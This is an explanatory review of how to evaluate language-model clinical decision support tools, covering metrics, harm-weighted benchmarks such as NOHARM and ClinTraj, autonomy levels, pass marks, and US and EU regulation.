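# Evaluating language models for clinical decision support: explanations, fairness, workflow and clinician trust

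## What these systems do and what accuracy scores leave out

Clinical decision support is software that suggests diagnoses, tests or treatments for a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. The simplest kind is an alert. A programmer writes a rule, and the software shows a warning whenever a patient's record fits it, for instance when a doctor orders a certain antibiotic for someone taking the blood thinner warfarin. A risk score uses statistics to turn a fixed list of facts about a patient into a probability. The American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator uses 21 facts known before an operation to estimate the chances of death and complications. Its developers built it from the records of 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals.

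Large language models (LLMs), by contrast, are AI systems that are trained on text and answer in free text. A clinician can paste in a disorganized account of a patient and get back a few paragraphs on the likely diagnoses, the tests to order, and a drug and its dose. Nobody wrote a rule for that patient, there is no fixed list of inputs, and the model can give different answers to the same question. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects testing. Anyone could check the surgical calculator's predictions against records of whether each patient had died or had a complication, but there is no single correct answer to compare with an LLM's paragraph.

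### The forms they take and who uses them

The simplest system is a chatbot such as ChatGPT, open in a browser next to the patient's record. A retrieval system first searches medical sources, then writes its answer from what it finds. OpenEvidence, which is free to verified clinicians in the United States, searches journals and guidelines under agreements with their publishers, and Elsevier's ClinicalKey AI searches that company's own books and journals. Other tools are built into the electronic patient record, so they already have the notes and laboratory results and can show advice before anyone asks for it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Epic, the market leader in such records, whose built-in assistant drafts notes and messages and identifies imaging follow-ups from the chart.

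Physicians have adopted these tools quickly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of respondents had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were unsure which applications their practice offers. All three figures cover AI of any kind, including billing software. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%; only 17% reported "assistive diagnosis".

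That last number may understate how often doctors ask an LLM diagnostic questions, because someone who asks OpenEvidence what could explain a patient's fever might well select "research summaries" on the survey. Surveys that asked hospitalists (clinicians who look after inpatients) about specific tasks found much more diagnostic use. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla (2026) surveyed hospitalists at one academic hospital, and 54 of the 70 responded. Thirty-six used AI in clinical work, 28 of them OpenEvidence and only four ChatGPT. Of the 36, 31 used it to list possible diagnoses, though most said they did so less than a quarter of the time. Bressman, Auerbach and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 255 respondents at eight institutions in *Use of large language models by academic hospitalists*. There, 67.1% had used an LLM clinically, mainly for questions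 of diagnosis and management, but only half of those users did so frequently. OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of US doctors use its product every day, which is hard to reconcile with any of these figures.

### Four measures, and a plan they do not fit

Evaluators usually use measures designed for tools that answer yes or no. A hypothetical tool, for example, might assess whether a patient has a blood clot in the lung. Scans have already shown which of ten patients have one. The tool gives each patient a score between 0 and 1 and flags those who score 0.5 or above.

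| Scan result | Scores from the tool | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot (4 patients) | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 | 3 | 1 |
| No clot (6 patients) | 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 2 | 4 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The tool correctly flagged three patients with clots and correctly did not flag four patients without them, so its accuracy is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which here is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Recall, which clinicians usually call sensitivity, is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, which here is 3 out of 4, or 75%.

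AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the tool ranks patients, regardless of the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The tool ranks 22 of them correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.92. It gets two wrong because the patient with a clot who scored 0.4 falls below the two healthy patients who scored 0.6 and 0.5. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

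Accuracy can mislead when a condition is rare. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example: if 5% of notes document a condition, a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case, so its recall is zero. Careful evaluators therefore report more than one metric.

An evaluator cannot compute AUC directly from a treatment plan, because AUC summarizes performance at every possible cut-off and so requires a graded score. Lowering the cut-off in the table to 0.4 lets the tool catch the fourth clot with no extra false alarms, but a plan that reads "start a blood thinner, check kidney function, repeat the scan only if symptoms return" has no cut-off to lower. An evaluator can have the model assign a probability to one diagnosis and compute an AUC from that, but the result measures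 only how well the model ranks patients on that diagnosis and leaves the rest of the plan ungraded.

Precision and recall carry over better. If specialists first list the actions a case calls for, an evaluator can count how many of the model's recommendations were appropriate and how many appropriate actions it left out, as Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) do in *First, do NOHARM*. Automatically comparing the model's wording with a reference answer takes less work but is much worse. McKinney and colleagues warn that such measures can be insensitive to negations and numbers, which is a serious flaw in medicine because "give the anticoagulant" and "do not give the anticoagulant" share nearly all their words. So clinicians grade the answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, or a second language model (an LLM judge) does so. Evaluators very often reduce these grades to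 a single percentage of answers judged correct, and readers take that percentage as the quality of the tool.

### From output to patient

An answer on a screen has not yet helped or harmed anyone. Several things have to happen first:

model output → what the clinician reads → what the clinician decides → what the clinician does → what happens to the patient

An accuracy score measures a tool's answer but leaves out what the doctor and patient do with it. Suppose an LLM tool recommends an antibiotic for a woman with a urinary infection who takes warfarin. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, and the answer mentions this in its fourth paragraph. An accuracy score might not count the answer as an error, because it includes the warning. But a hurried doctor may read only the first two lines. A doctor who reads everything may choose another drug, or may judge the risk small and prescribe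 the antibiotic anyway. That doctor may then order an early blood test or forget to, and the patient may not understand that she has to come back for it.

Explanation belongs mainly to the second link. The reasons and sources a tool gives help a clinician tell a good answer from a bad one, at least when the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Reliance is what the clinician does with the advice between reading it and deciding. Clinicians can follow wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject or ignore right advice (under-reliance). Suppose two wards use the same tool, and it is right in 85 of 100 cases on each. Doctors on the first ward accept every answer, so all 15 errors become decisions. Doctors on the second catch ten of the errors but also dismiss 20 of the correct answers. The tool's accuracy score is 85% on both wards, so it doesn't show this difference in reliance.

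Workflow covers the timing and effort involved at each step, including whether the advice arrives before the doctor has signed the prescription, how long it takes to read, and what other work is waiting. Timing also affects how much doctors rely on the advice. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that show the AI's answer at the outset, systems that add it after the physician has made a first judgment, and systems that answer only on request. The same answer could have a different effect in each, since a doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis has something to compare it with.

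Unfairness can arise at more than one stage between the model's output and the patient's outcome. A model may give different answers for patients whose clinical facts are the same. Even when a model treats everyone alike, some patients can end up worse off, for example because the doctor would need an interpreter to check a doubtful suggestion and skips the check, or because the instructions come only in English.

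Patil and colleagues distinguish between evaluating a model alone, against a fixed set of questions, and evaluating clinicians and the model together in the setting where they work. They argue that hospitals and regulators should ask for both before giving a system more autonomy. Tests of the model alone are worth running because they are quick and can rule out a bad tool before it reaches patients, but they cannot establish that a good tool improves care.

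### Two tools with the same score

A single accuracy percentage can also mislead before any clinician uses the tool. Suppose a hospital tests two tools on the same 100 vignettes, or written patient cases, 20 of which involve a patient who speaks little English. Clinicians mark every answer right or wrong, and each tool gets 85 right.

The first tool's 15 errors are mild and scattered, such as suggesting a repeat cholesterol test some months early or a follow-up visit in two weeks when six would do. The second tool makes ten errors of that sort and five dangerous ones, four of which concern patients who speak little English. One possible cause is that notes from interpreted visits are sometimes short. If a note omits that a patient takes warfarin, a model that treats the omission as "no blood thinner" will write a fluent recommendation for the wrong antibiotic.

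| | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right, all 100 cases | 85 (85%) | 85 (85%) |
| Dangerous errors | 0 | 5 |
| Right, 20 patients with little English | 17 (85%) | 14 (70%) |
| Right, other 80 patients | 68 (85%) | 71 (89%) |
| Dangerous errors, little English | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Dangerous errors, other patients | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |

Any hospital would prefer one of these two tools to the other, but both score 85% on accuracy. Testing more cases of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. Precision and recall would not separate the tools either if the evaluator counts every item equally, because a missed drug interaction would count the same as a missed cholesterol test. To tell the tools apart, the evaluator needs to grade how much harm each error could do and plan in advance to break down the results by patient group, with enough patients in each group.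 Four dangerous errors in 20 cases are enough to stop a purchase, but they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%, which is far too wide a range to show how large the gap is.

Safeguards against averaging can also miss dangerous errors. Smodiš, Ivanišević and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, score medical LLMs from 0 to 5 on many dimensions and declare a system unfit for clinical use if any dimension falls below 1, however good the rest. The principle is sound, but on their conversion scale five unsafe answers in 100 earn a 2 or a 3, so the second tool's dangerous errors would not trigger the rule. Agreement rates can hide the same problem when a language model does the grading. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct two LLM judges that each agree with clinicians on 95 of 100 notes. One misses all five unsafe notes, while the other catches all five and raises five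 false alarms.

### What published evaluations have measured

Research on medical LLMs has focused mostly on accuracy. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies published up to February 2024. Of these, 95.4% assessed accuracy, 15.8% assessed fairness, bias or toxicity, 4.6% assessed practical deployment issues, and 1.2% assessed calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Only 5% of the studies used data from real patient care.

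A later review, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026), found a similar emphasis on accuracy. It covered 247 studies from a January 2025 literature search and sorted them by the terms they used for their measures. Accuracy appeared in 57.9%, robustness in 6.9% and explainability in 6.1%. The accuracy figure is lower than in the earlier review, probably in part because related measures such as completeness and reliability were sorted under other headings. Fairness and inclusiveness appeared in 37.7%, but this category includes terms like "concise" and "comprehensive", so a study could be counted without comparing groups of patients. Explainability likewise includes readability and clarity, so even 6.1% is a generous estimate of the share of studies that tested whether a model's stated reasons were its real ones.

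The largest count, in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), covers 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, and 1,048 used real patient data. Only 19 of the studies using real patient data were prospective randomized trials. At least a quarter of all the studies had a sample size below 30. A tool that makes a dangerous error in 5% of cases has about a one in five chance of making none in a test of 30 cases.

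## Setting the intended use, the comparison and the pass marks

Evaluators should write a short plan before any testing starts. The plan names who will use the tool, which patients and decisions it is for, what the software may do without a clinician's approval, what the evaluators will compare it with, and which result would stop the launch. If a hospital sees the results before deciding how many dangerous errors are too many, it will usually find a way to pass the tool. By then it has paid for the pilot, some of the staff like the software, and five bad answers in 100 are easy to blame on odd cases.

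Evaluators know which cases to collect when the intended use is as specific as "suggests whether to order a urine culture and which antibiotic to prescribe, for adults who have urinary symptoms and are not pregnant". "Helps family doctors with infections" is too vague to test. With the specific version, staff can also recognise when they have gone beyond the tested use, for instance with a feverish child.

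### Compared with what

Suppose a tool gives dangerous advice in 3 of 100 cases. If the clinic's doctors make dangerous choices in 6 of 100 similar cases, the tool might help them. If they do so in only 1 of 100, the tool will probably do harm unless they catch most of its errors.

Usual care, the obvious comparator, already includes an LLM for many doctors. A comparison with doctors working without AI shows whether AI helps at all, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a particular product needs to know whether it outperforms the free tools its doctors already use.

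Evaluators also need a standard for grading answers when there is no single correct one. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released a discussion paper for comment, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by the consultancy Innolitics, the agency is considering either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice as the standard. The panel is the harder standard, since several specialists with time to confer will think of things that a typical doctor misses between appointments. A tool can fall short of the panel and still improve on the care that patients get now. It makes sense to use a panel to find dangerous errors and the clinic's own doctors to judge whether the tool is worth having.

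### How much the software may do on its own

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical LLMs into four levels and matches each level to the evidence it needs.

| Level | What the software may do | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: inform | Explain general medical facts | "What is MRI?" | Accuracy, completeness, readability |
| L1: transform and aggregate | Extract and combine information from records and literature | List the drugs in a discharge note | Missing facts; whether the sources support the answer |
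| L2: decision support | Recommend something for a particular patient | Is an MRI appropriate here? | Consistent reasoning, calibration, willingness to decline, unsafe advice, fairness |
| L3: supervised agent | Prepare actions for a clinician to approve | Draft an order and queue it for sign-off | Whether each action matches the clinical intent; a full audit trail |

A tool at each level must also pass the tests for the levels below it, so an L3 system has to pass the tests in all four rows. For example, an L2 tool that drops warfarin from the medication list has failed at an L1 task, and its choice of antibiotic will be unreliable even if its later reasoning is good.

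A product's level depends on how people use it as well as on what its supplier calls it. A doctor who asks a chatbot how a drug works is using it at L0, but if the doctor pastes in a patient's history and asks what to prescribe, the use becomes L2. Innolitics reports that FDA's thinking is similar. The agency would judge a conversation by where it could realistically lead, and would still consider an answer directive if it included a line telling the user to talk to a doctor.

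At L2 the plan should also set how often the tool may decline to answer. Ye and colleagues prefer a system that is 99% accurate on the 20% of cases it accepts to one that is 80% accurate on 80% of cases. Over 1,000 cases, the first system answers 200 and gets 2 wrong, while the second answers 800 and gets 160 wrong. But the first saves little work because it declines 800 cases. A tool could meet any limit on errors by declining every case, so the limit needs to come with some penalty for declining.

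The levels leave out how bad a mistake would be. FDA's discussion paper adds this as a separate scale. In Innolitics' account, software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even though both act autonomously. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure*, point out that a task's risk also varies with the patient. Booking a follow-up visit is usually low-risk, but not for someone with recent low blood pressure and worsening kidney function. The plan should state both the level and the worst plausible result of a wrong answer.

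### What two frameworks settle and what they leave open

The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, written by a work group of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), lists ten metrics for decision support. CHAI's members include health systems and technology companies. In *Large language models in healthcare*, Ferreira and Rosa (2026) review 78 studies and propose five dimensions of evaluation: technical performance, clinical validity and harm, equity, workflow, and governance, which covers logging, oversight and updates. They also sort uses into three tiers of risk.

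The two frameworks overlap heavily. Both call for expert review of potential harm, results broken down by patient group, stress tests with difficult inputs, and measurements of time and of how often clinicians override the tool. Both also call for these checks to continue after launch.

Published guidance differs on numerical pass marks. CHAI suggests at least 90% agreement with specialty guidelines, citations that are all verifiable, and hallucinations (invented statements) in fewer than 5% of answers with references. It also suggests a gap of no more than 5–10% in accuracy or calibration between sites or demographic groups. It gives no other numerical benchmarks, even for its three safety metrics. The hallucination limit is hard to defend for a busy tool, because one giving 200 referenced answers a day could pass with invented statements in nearly ten of them. Another entry in the same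 framework recommends a hallucination rate near zero. CHAI also schedules clinicians' ratings of harm for after implementation, which is too late for clinicians to first assess harm.

Ferreira and Rosa give no pass marks. Their highest tier covers systems that influence diagnosis or treatment. A tool in that tier must report calibrated confidence and abstain when a case is too ambiguous, and a clinician must sign off every output that directly affects a decision. The evaluator has to decide how good the calibration should be and how ambiguous is too ambiguous. Choosing the tier also takes judgement, because decision-support drafts that a clinician must sign belong in the middle tier, yet any such draft can influence treatment, which is a criterion for the highest. Ferreira and Rosa acknowledge that the evidence is thin, since 89% of the studies they reviewed were benchmarks or simulations.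 With either framework, the hospital still has to decide how much harm it will accept.

### The order of the tests

Evaluators should first test the system without clinicians. They should test the product as the hospital will install it, with its search function and built-in instructions, not just the underlying language model. FDA's discussion paper takes the same position, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Evaluators can use vignettes or replay old records. Zhu and colleagues recommend entering the information in each record in the order it originally arrived, to see whether the system revises its advice when, say, a new potassium result comes in. But a replayed record cannot show what clinicians would have done with the advice, or what would have happened to the patient under a different plan.

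Next, clinicians work through simulated cases with and without the tool. The evaluators can plant wrong advice, which would be unethical with real patients, and count how often clinicians follow it. But the clinicians know they are being watched, and they don't face the time pressure of having patients waiting.

In silent running, the tool works on real patients' data, but its answers are hidden from the clinicians treating those patients. Evaluators can see how the tool handles the missing laboratory values and badly copied notes that vignettes leave out, and they can count the alerts it would have raised. They cannot learn how much clinicians would rely on the tool, because the clinicians never see its answers. Silent running also suits tools that read the record automatically much better than it suits chatbots, since few doctors will type in a question when they cannot see the reply.

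In limited live use, a few clinicians use the tool under close supervision. This can expose confusing screens, workarounds and serious errors, but it usually can't show an effect on health because it involves too few patients and has no proper control group. Showing an effect requires a trial, which may take so long that the supplier replaces the model before the results appear. According to Innolitics, the FDA has suggested that some devices might not need a prospective study.

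Reporting guidelines exist for most of these stages. TRIPOD-LLM suits tests of the model alone and silent running, DECIDE-AI suits limited live use, and CONSORT-AI suits randomized trials. Simulations with clinicians fall between TRIPOD-LLM and DECIDE-AI, so it is best to draw on both when reporting them. These guidelines list what a paper should disclose but set no pass marks, so a study can follow one fully even if the tool it describes performs badly.

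DECIDE-AI (Vasey and colleagues, 2022) is the most useful of them on human factors, meaning how people work with the system. Researchers who follow it describe how they studied human factors and which users they involved. They then report on usability, how users' performance changed with practice, how often users agreed with the system, and why users didn't follow its advice when they disagreed. Ferreira and Rosa are wrong to mark DECIDE-AI as not addressing workflow or human factors, although it does leave the choice of measure to the researchers.

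### What the law requires in late 2026

In the United States, a tool's intended use helps determine whether the FDA regulates it as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's notes or published guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

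FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued in January, explains how the agency reads the last condition. The supplier should state the intended users and patients, the inputs the software needs, and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated it. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and identify any that are missing. FDA considers software for urgent decisions unable to meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the agency has still not clarified which decisions count as time-critical.

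The new guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The August discussion paper does not change this, because FDA states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal for new policy.

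In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), and override or stop it. This duty does not yet apply to medical devices. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment moved the compliance date for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for triaging emergency patients, have until 2 December 2027.

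Neither rule explicitly requires evidence that clinicians catch the tool's errors, though FDA says developers may need usability testing in some cases. A doctor may never open the sources on the screen, or may never override the advice despite being free to. A hospital that wants to know whether its clinicians catch the tool's errors has to measure how often they do.

### A one-page plan for an invented tool

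Six primary-care clinics want to test an LLM tool for urinary infections. Their plan might look like this, with figures that are only illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Users | Doctors and nurse practitioners at the six clinics |
| Patients | Adults with urinary symptoms; not pregnant, no signs of sepsis |
| Decision and autonomy | Whether to order a culture and which antibiotic to give; L2, cannot place orders |
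| Worst plausible error | A dangerous drug interaction or a missed sepsis |
| Comparator | The same clinicians with the guidelines and reference tools they use now |
| Stop rule | The medical director cancels the launch if the tool misses any pass mark, and suspends live use after any severe error |

| Dimension | Measure | Stage | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Plans that fit the local guideline in 300 vignettes, counting a refusal as a miss | Model alone | At least 90% |
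| Potential harm | Answers to the same vignettes that could cause severe harm, by what they recommend or omit | Model alone | None |
| Explanation | Citations, in a random 200, that exist and support the advice | Model alone | All 200 |
| Equal treatment | Gap in correct plans between patients who need an interpreter and others | Model alone | At most 5 percentage points |
| Reliance | Planted wrong suggestions that clinicians follow | Simulation | At most 10% |
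| Workload | Median time from opening the record to signing the plan | Limited live use | No longer than with the comparator |
| Oversight | Answers with a log of the inputs, model version and clinician's decision | Limited live use | All |

The pass mark of zero severe errors needs all 300 vignettes, because even with that many, a tool that makes a severe error in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of meeting that mark. The equal-treatment mark also needs enough patients in each group. The plan has no pass mark for trust, because high trust in a poor tool is dangerous.

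### Why the pass marks stay separate

A single average score can hide a tool's poor performance on one dimension. Suppose a hospital board wants one score for comparing several products, so the evaluators rate each tool from 0 to 100 on five dimensions and require an average of at least 85. A tool that scores 97 for correctness, 98 for explanation, 96 for workload, 94 for reliance and 55 for equal treatment averages 88 and passes. In that average, the time saved for doctors helps offset bad advice to patients who need an interpreter, although those patients gain little from the time saved.

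Changing the weights does not solve this. If equal treatment counts double, the tool's score drops to 82.5 and it fails, but an otherwise identical tool that scores 70 for equal treatment gets 87.5 and passes. A heavier weight makes it harder for high scores elsewhere to offset a low score for equal treatment, but still allows it. A separate pass mark for equal treatment prevents this, provided the evaluators set it at a level that patients could accept.

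A drawback of separate pass marks is that a good tool can miss one by chance. If a tool has a 90% chance of meeting each of seven marks, and the results are independent, it has only a 48% chance of meeting them all. Larger tests reduce this problem, and so does setting pass marks only for failures that would stop the launch. The evaluators can report everything else without setting a pass mark for it. If two tools meet every mark, a weighted average is a reasonable way to choose between them.

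## Measuring potential harm, including what the system fails to recommend

The six clinics' plan allows no answers that could cause severe harm. To apply that pass mark, graders need to agree on what counts as severe and know what a good answer would contain. An answer can cause harm by recommending something the patient should not have, such as an antibiotic she is allergic to (a harm of commission), or by failing to recommend something she needs, such as a blood test (a harm of omission). Omissions are harder to spot because the grader has to notice what is missing from a fluent and otherwise correct answer.

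Tests on written cases and old records measure potential harm, which is the harm that could result if someone followed the system's advice exactly. They don't directly measure observed harm, meaning the injuries and delays that patients actually suffer, because no patient receives the advice.

### How NOHARM builds its answer key

Wu and colleagues built the NOHARM benchmark from electronic consultations, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the record. Three physicians drew 149 proposed cases from 4,356 such exchanges at Stanford, changing incidental details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then made small corrections or additions to 61% of the cases. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and every specialist who reviewed a case had to approve it.

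For each case, the specialists also picked ten variants from 20 that an LLM had generated. Each variant changes something that should not affect the advice, such as an unrelated item in the medical history. Every model did worse on these 1,000 variants than on the original cases, but performance dropped less for the retrieval systems than for the general-purpose LLMs.

An answer key for a treatment plan has to cover bad actions as well as good ones. The team asked eight LLMs for appropriate and inappropriate recommendations on each case, then merged near-duplicates among the 17,278 suggestions, leaving 4,249 possible actions. Three board-certified physicians independently rated every action on a nine-point scale, giving 12,747 ratings. The scale adapts the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, an established way for expert panels to judge whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its harms.

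| Rating | The action | Error | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Should be in the plan | Leaving it out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Should be in the plan | Leaving it out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Should be in the plan | Leaving it out | Mild | 1 |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | None | None | 1/3 |
| 3 | Should not be in the plan | Recommending it | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Should not be in the plan | Recommending it | Moderate | 8 |
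| 1 | Should not be in the plan | Recommending it | Severe | 24 |

The ratings cover medical harm to the patient, not cost. The three physicians' ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it is downgraded to moderate.

### Scoring one case by hand

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin has a kidney infection. The panel has rated five actions, and two tools have each written a plan.

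| Action | Rating | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start an antibiotic today | 9 | 24 | Yes | No, waits for the culture |
| Check her blood clotting within a few days | 8 | 8 | No | Yes |
| Tell her when to go to hospital | 8 | 8 | No | Yes |
| Send urine for culture | 7 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat the culture after she recovers | 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Severity-weighted recall is the weight of the appropriate actions in the plan divided by the weight of all the appropriate actions. Plan A scores (24 + 1) / 41, or 61%. Severity-weighted precision is the weight of the appropriate actions in the plan divided by the weight of everything in the plan that matches the answer key. Plan A scores 25/26, or 96%, because its only wrong recommendation is a mild one. The F1 score combines the two measures:

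F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Plan A has an F1 of 0.75. Plan B has a recall of 17/41 and a precision of 17/18, which give an F1 of 0.58. If every action had counted equally, plan B would have had the higher F1, 0.75 against 0.57, even though it leaves a kidney infection untreated until the culture comes back. Partial matches get half credit, so if plan A had named the right antibiotic but the wrong dose, its recall would have fallen to 32%.

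The result for a single case can depend on one physician's rating. If one of the three physicians had rated the antibiotic 8 instead of 9, its weight would have dropped from 24 to 8, and plan B would have won by 0.79 to 0.51. A single rating matters much less over 100 cases. Wu and colleagues chose the weights 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of the models stays stable around those values, so a weight of 24 does not mean that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. F1 is therefore useful for ranking tools, but a hospital deciding whether a tool is safe should look first at the share of cases with a severe error.

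### What NOHARM found

Among 20 LLMs and four retrieval systems, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The four retrieval systems had the lowest rates and did not differ statistically significantly from one another. Prompting for a complete plan improved the general-purpose LLMs but made the retrieval systems worse, probably because the retrieval systems' suppliers had already tuned the built-in instructions. Having another model review a plan also helped if the final reviewer was a strong model.

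The benchmark also scores a plan that recommends nothing. This plan had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the systems. The worst system had potential for severe harm in about two-thirds as many cases. Doing nothing is a weak comparison for a clinic whose doctors already treat these patients. A closer one comes from a randomized study in which Wu and colleagues had generalist physicians work through the cases with and without AI.

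These percentages probably overstate how often the advice would mislead a competent doctor. The strict automated grader often counts an action as omitted when the plan only implies it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might reasonably leave to the doctor asking the question. The rates describe what could go wrong if a clinician treated the answer as the whole plan, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of real-world events. The cases are mostly low-urgency outpatient problems, so the results may not apply to hospital wards, where there can be less time to notice that something is missing.

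### Unsafe decisions on the way to a correct diagnosis

NOHARM grades a single answer to a single question. Hospital care involves a series of decisions, and a tool can reach the right diagnosis after several days of bad advice. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audits those earlier decisions with ClinTraj, a procedure that replays real admissions in the order that information arrived.

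Each replay starts at admission and pauses on every later day that brought new results. At each checkpoint, the system receives the results available so far and its own earlier decisions, but not what the real clinicians thought or planned. It must propose diagnoses, tests and treatment, and recommend whether the patient should stay, move to closer monitoring or go home. At the last checkpoint, it must give a final diagnosis.

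Graders rate the potential harm of each decision as none (0), mild (1), moderate (2) or severe (3), based on what anyone could have known at the time. A decision gets the rating of its most harmful part, which may be a necessary action it leaves out. Graders rate clinical validity separately, because an unjustified blood test can be nearly harmless. An LLM judge rated every decision. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds then independently rated the decisions in a sample of 300 runs, and senior physicians settled the larger disagreements. The main results use these human ratings.

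The team ran seven AI systems on the hospital cohort of 96 cardiology admissions in China. Of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm (95% confidence interval 43% to 67%), and 11.3% included one with severe potential harm. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision. As in NOHARM, omissions were the main problem. Omitted time-critical actions made up 42.0% of the failures, followed by settling on a diagnosis too early, at 15.0%.

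The 55.2% figure compares with 76.2% for 96 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of US hospital records, and 39.6% for 108 teaching cases. Part of the difference comes from the choice of systems, because data rules prevented the strongest ones from being run on the US records. The three open models tested on all three sources had a rate of 63.6% in the Chinese cohort.

Longer stays give a system more chances to go wrong. In the hospital cohort, between 23% and 29% of individual decisions were potentially unsafe, depending on the stage of the stay, so a rate above 50% for whole runs is not surprising. Length does not fully explain that rate, however, because it was still 40.5% when Chen and colleagues counted only two early checkpoints in each run.

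Replaying the record in order makes a large difference to what an evaluation finds. In a separate test, five systems saw all of the patient's results at every checkpoint. By the LLM judge's count, their final diagnoses were no better, but 88.7% of runs contained a clinically unacceptable decision, compared with 55.3% when the results arrived in order. Many of the extra failures were claims that relied on results not yet available at that point in the stay. Giving a system the whole record and asking about the first day therefore tests a task that doctors never face.

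As in any replay, no clinician can stop a bad recommendation, and a scan that the real doctors never ordered returns no result. The 55.2% therefore measures how often the advice became potentially harmful, and it does not show that more than half of the patients would have been hurt.

### What happens after someone corrects the system

Human oversight might limit this potential harm, if the system responds well to objections. ClinTraj tests this by stopping a run at its first error and continuing it several times from the same point, each time with different feedback. Clinicians rated the continuations for 150 errors from the three sources.

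| Feedback after the error | Error resolved at the next checkpoint | New potentially unsafe problem within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Rejection and a request to reconsider | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| The problem, the corrected action and the reason | 73.6% | 30.2% |

A bare rejection did almost nothing to resolve the error. A full explanation usually resolved it, whether written as a structured list or as ordinary prose, but new problems were 10.5 percentage points more common than after a bare rejection. That difference is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 19.1 points. After a full explanation, only 39.6% of errors ended with a defensible decision and no new potentially unsafe problem.

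Bad corrections explain little of this, since annotators judged that only 9% of corrections introduced a risk. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems keep following a correction after new results have made it outdated. For example, a doctor might tell the system to withhold a blood thinner until a scan rules out bleeding, and the system might still advise withholding it after the scan comes back clear. Claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21% of the new problems after a full correction and 13% after a rejection, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

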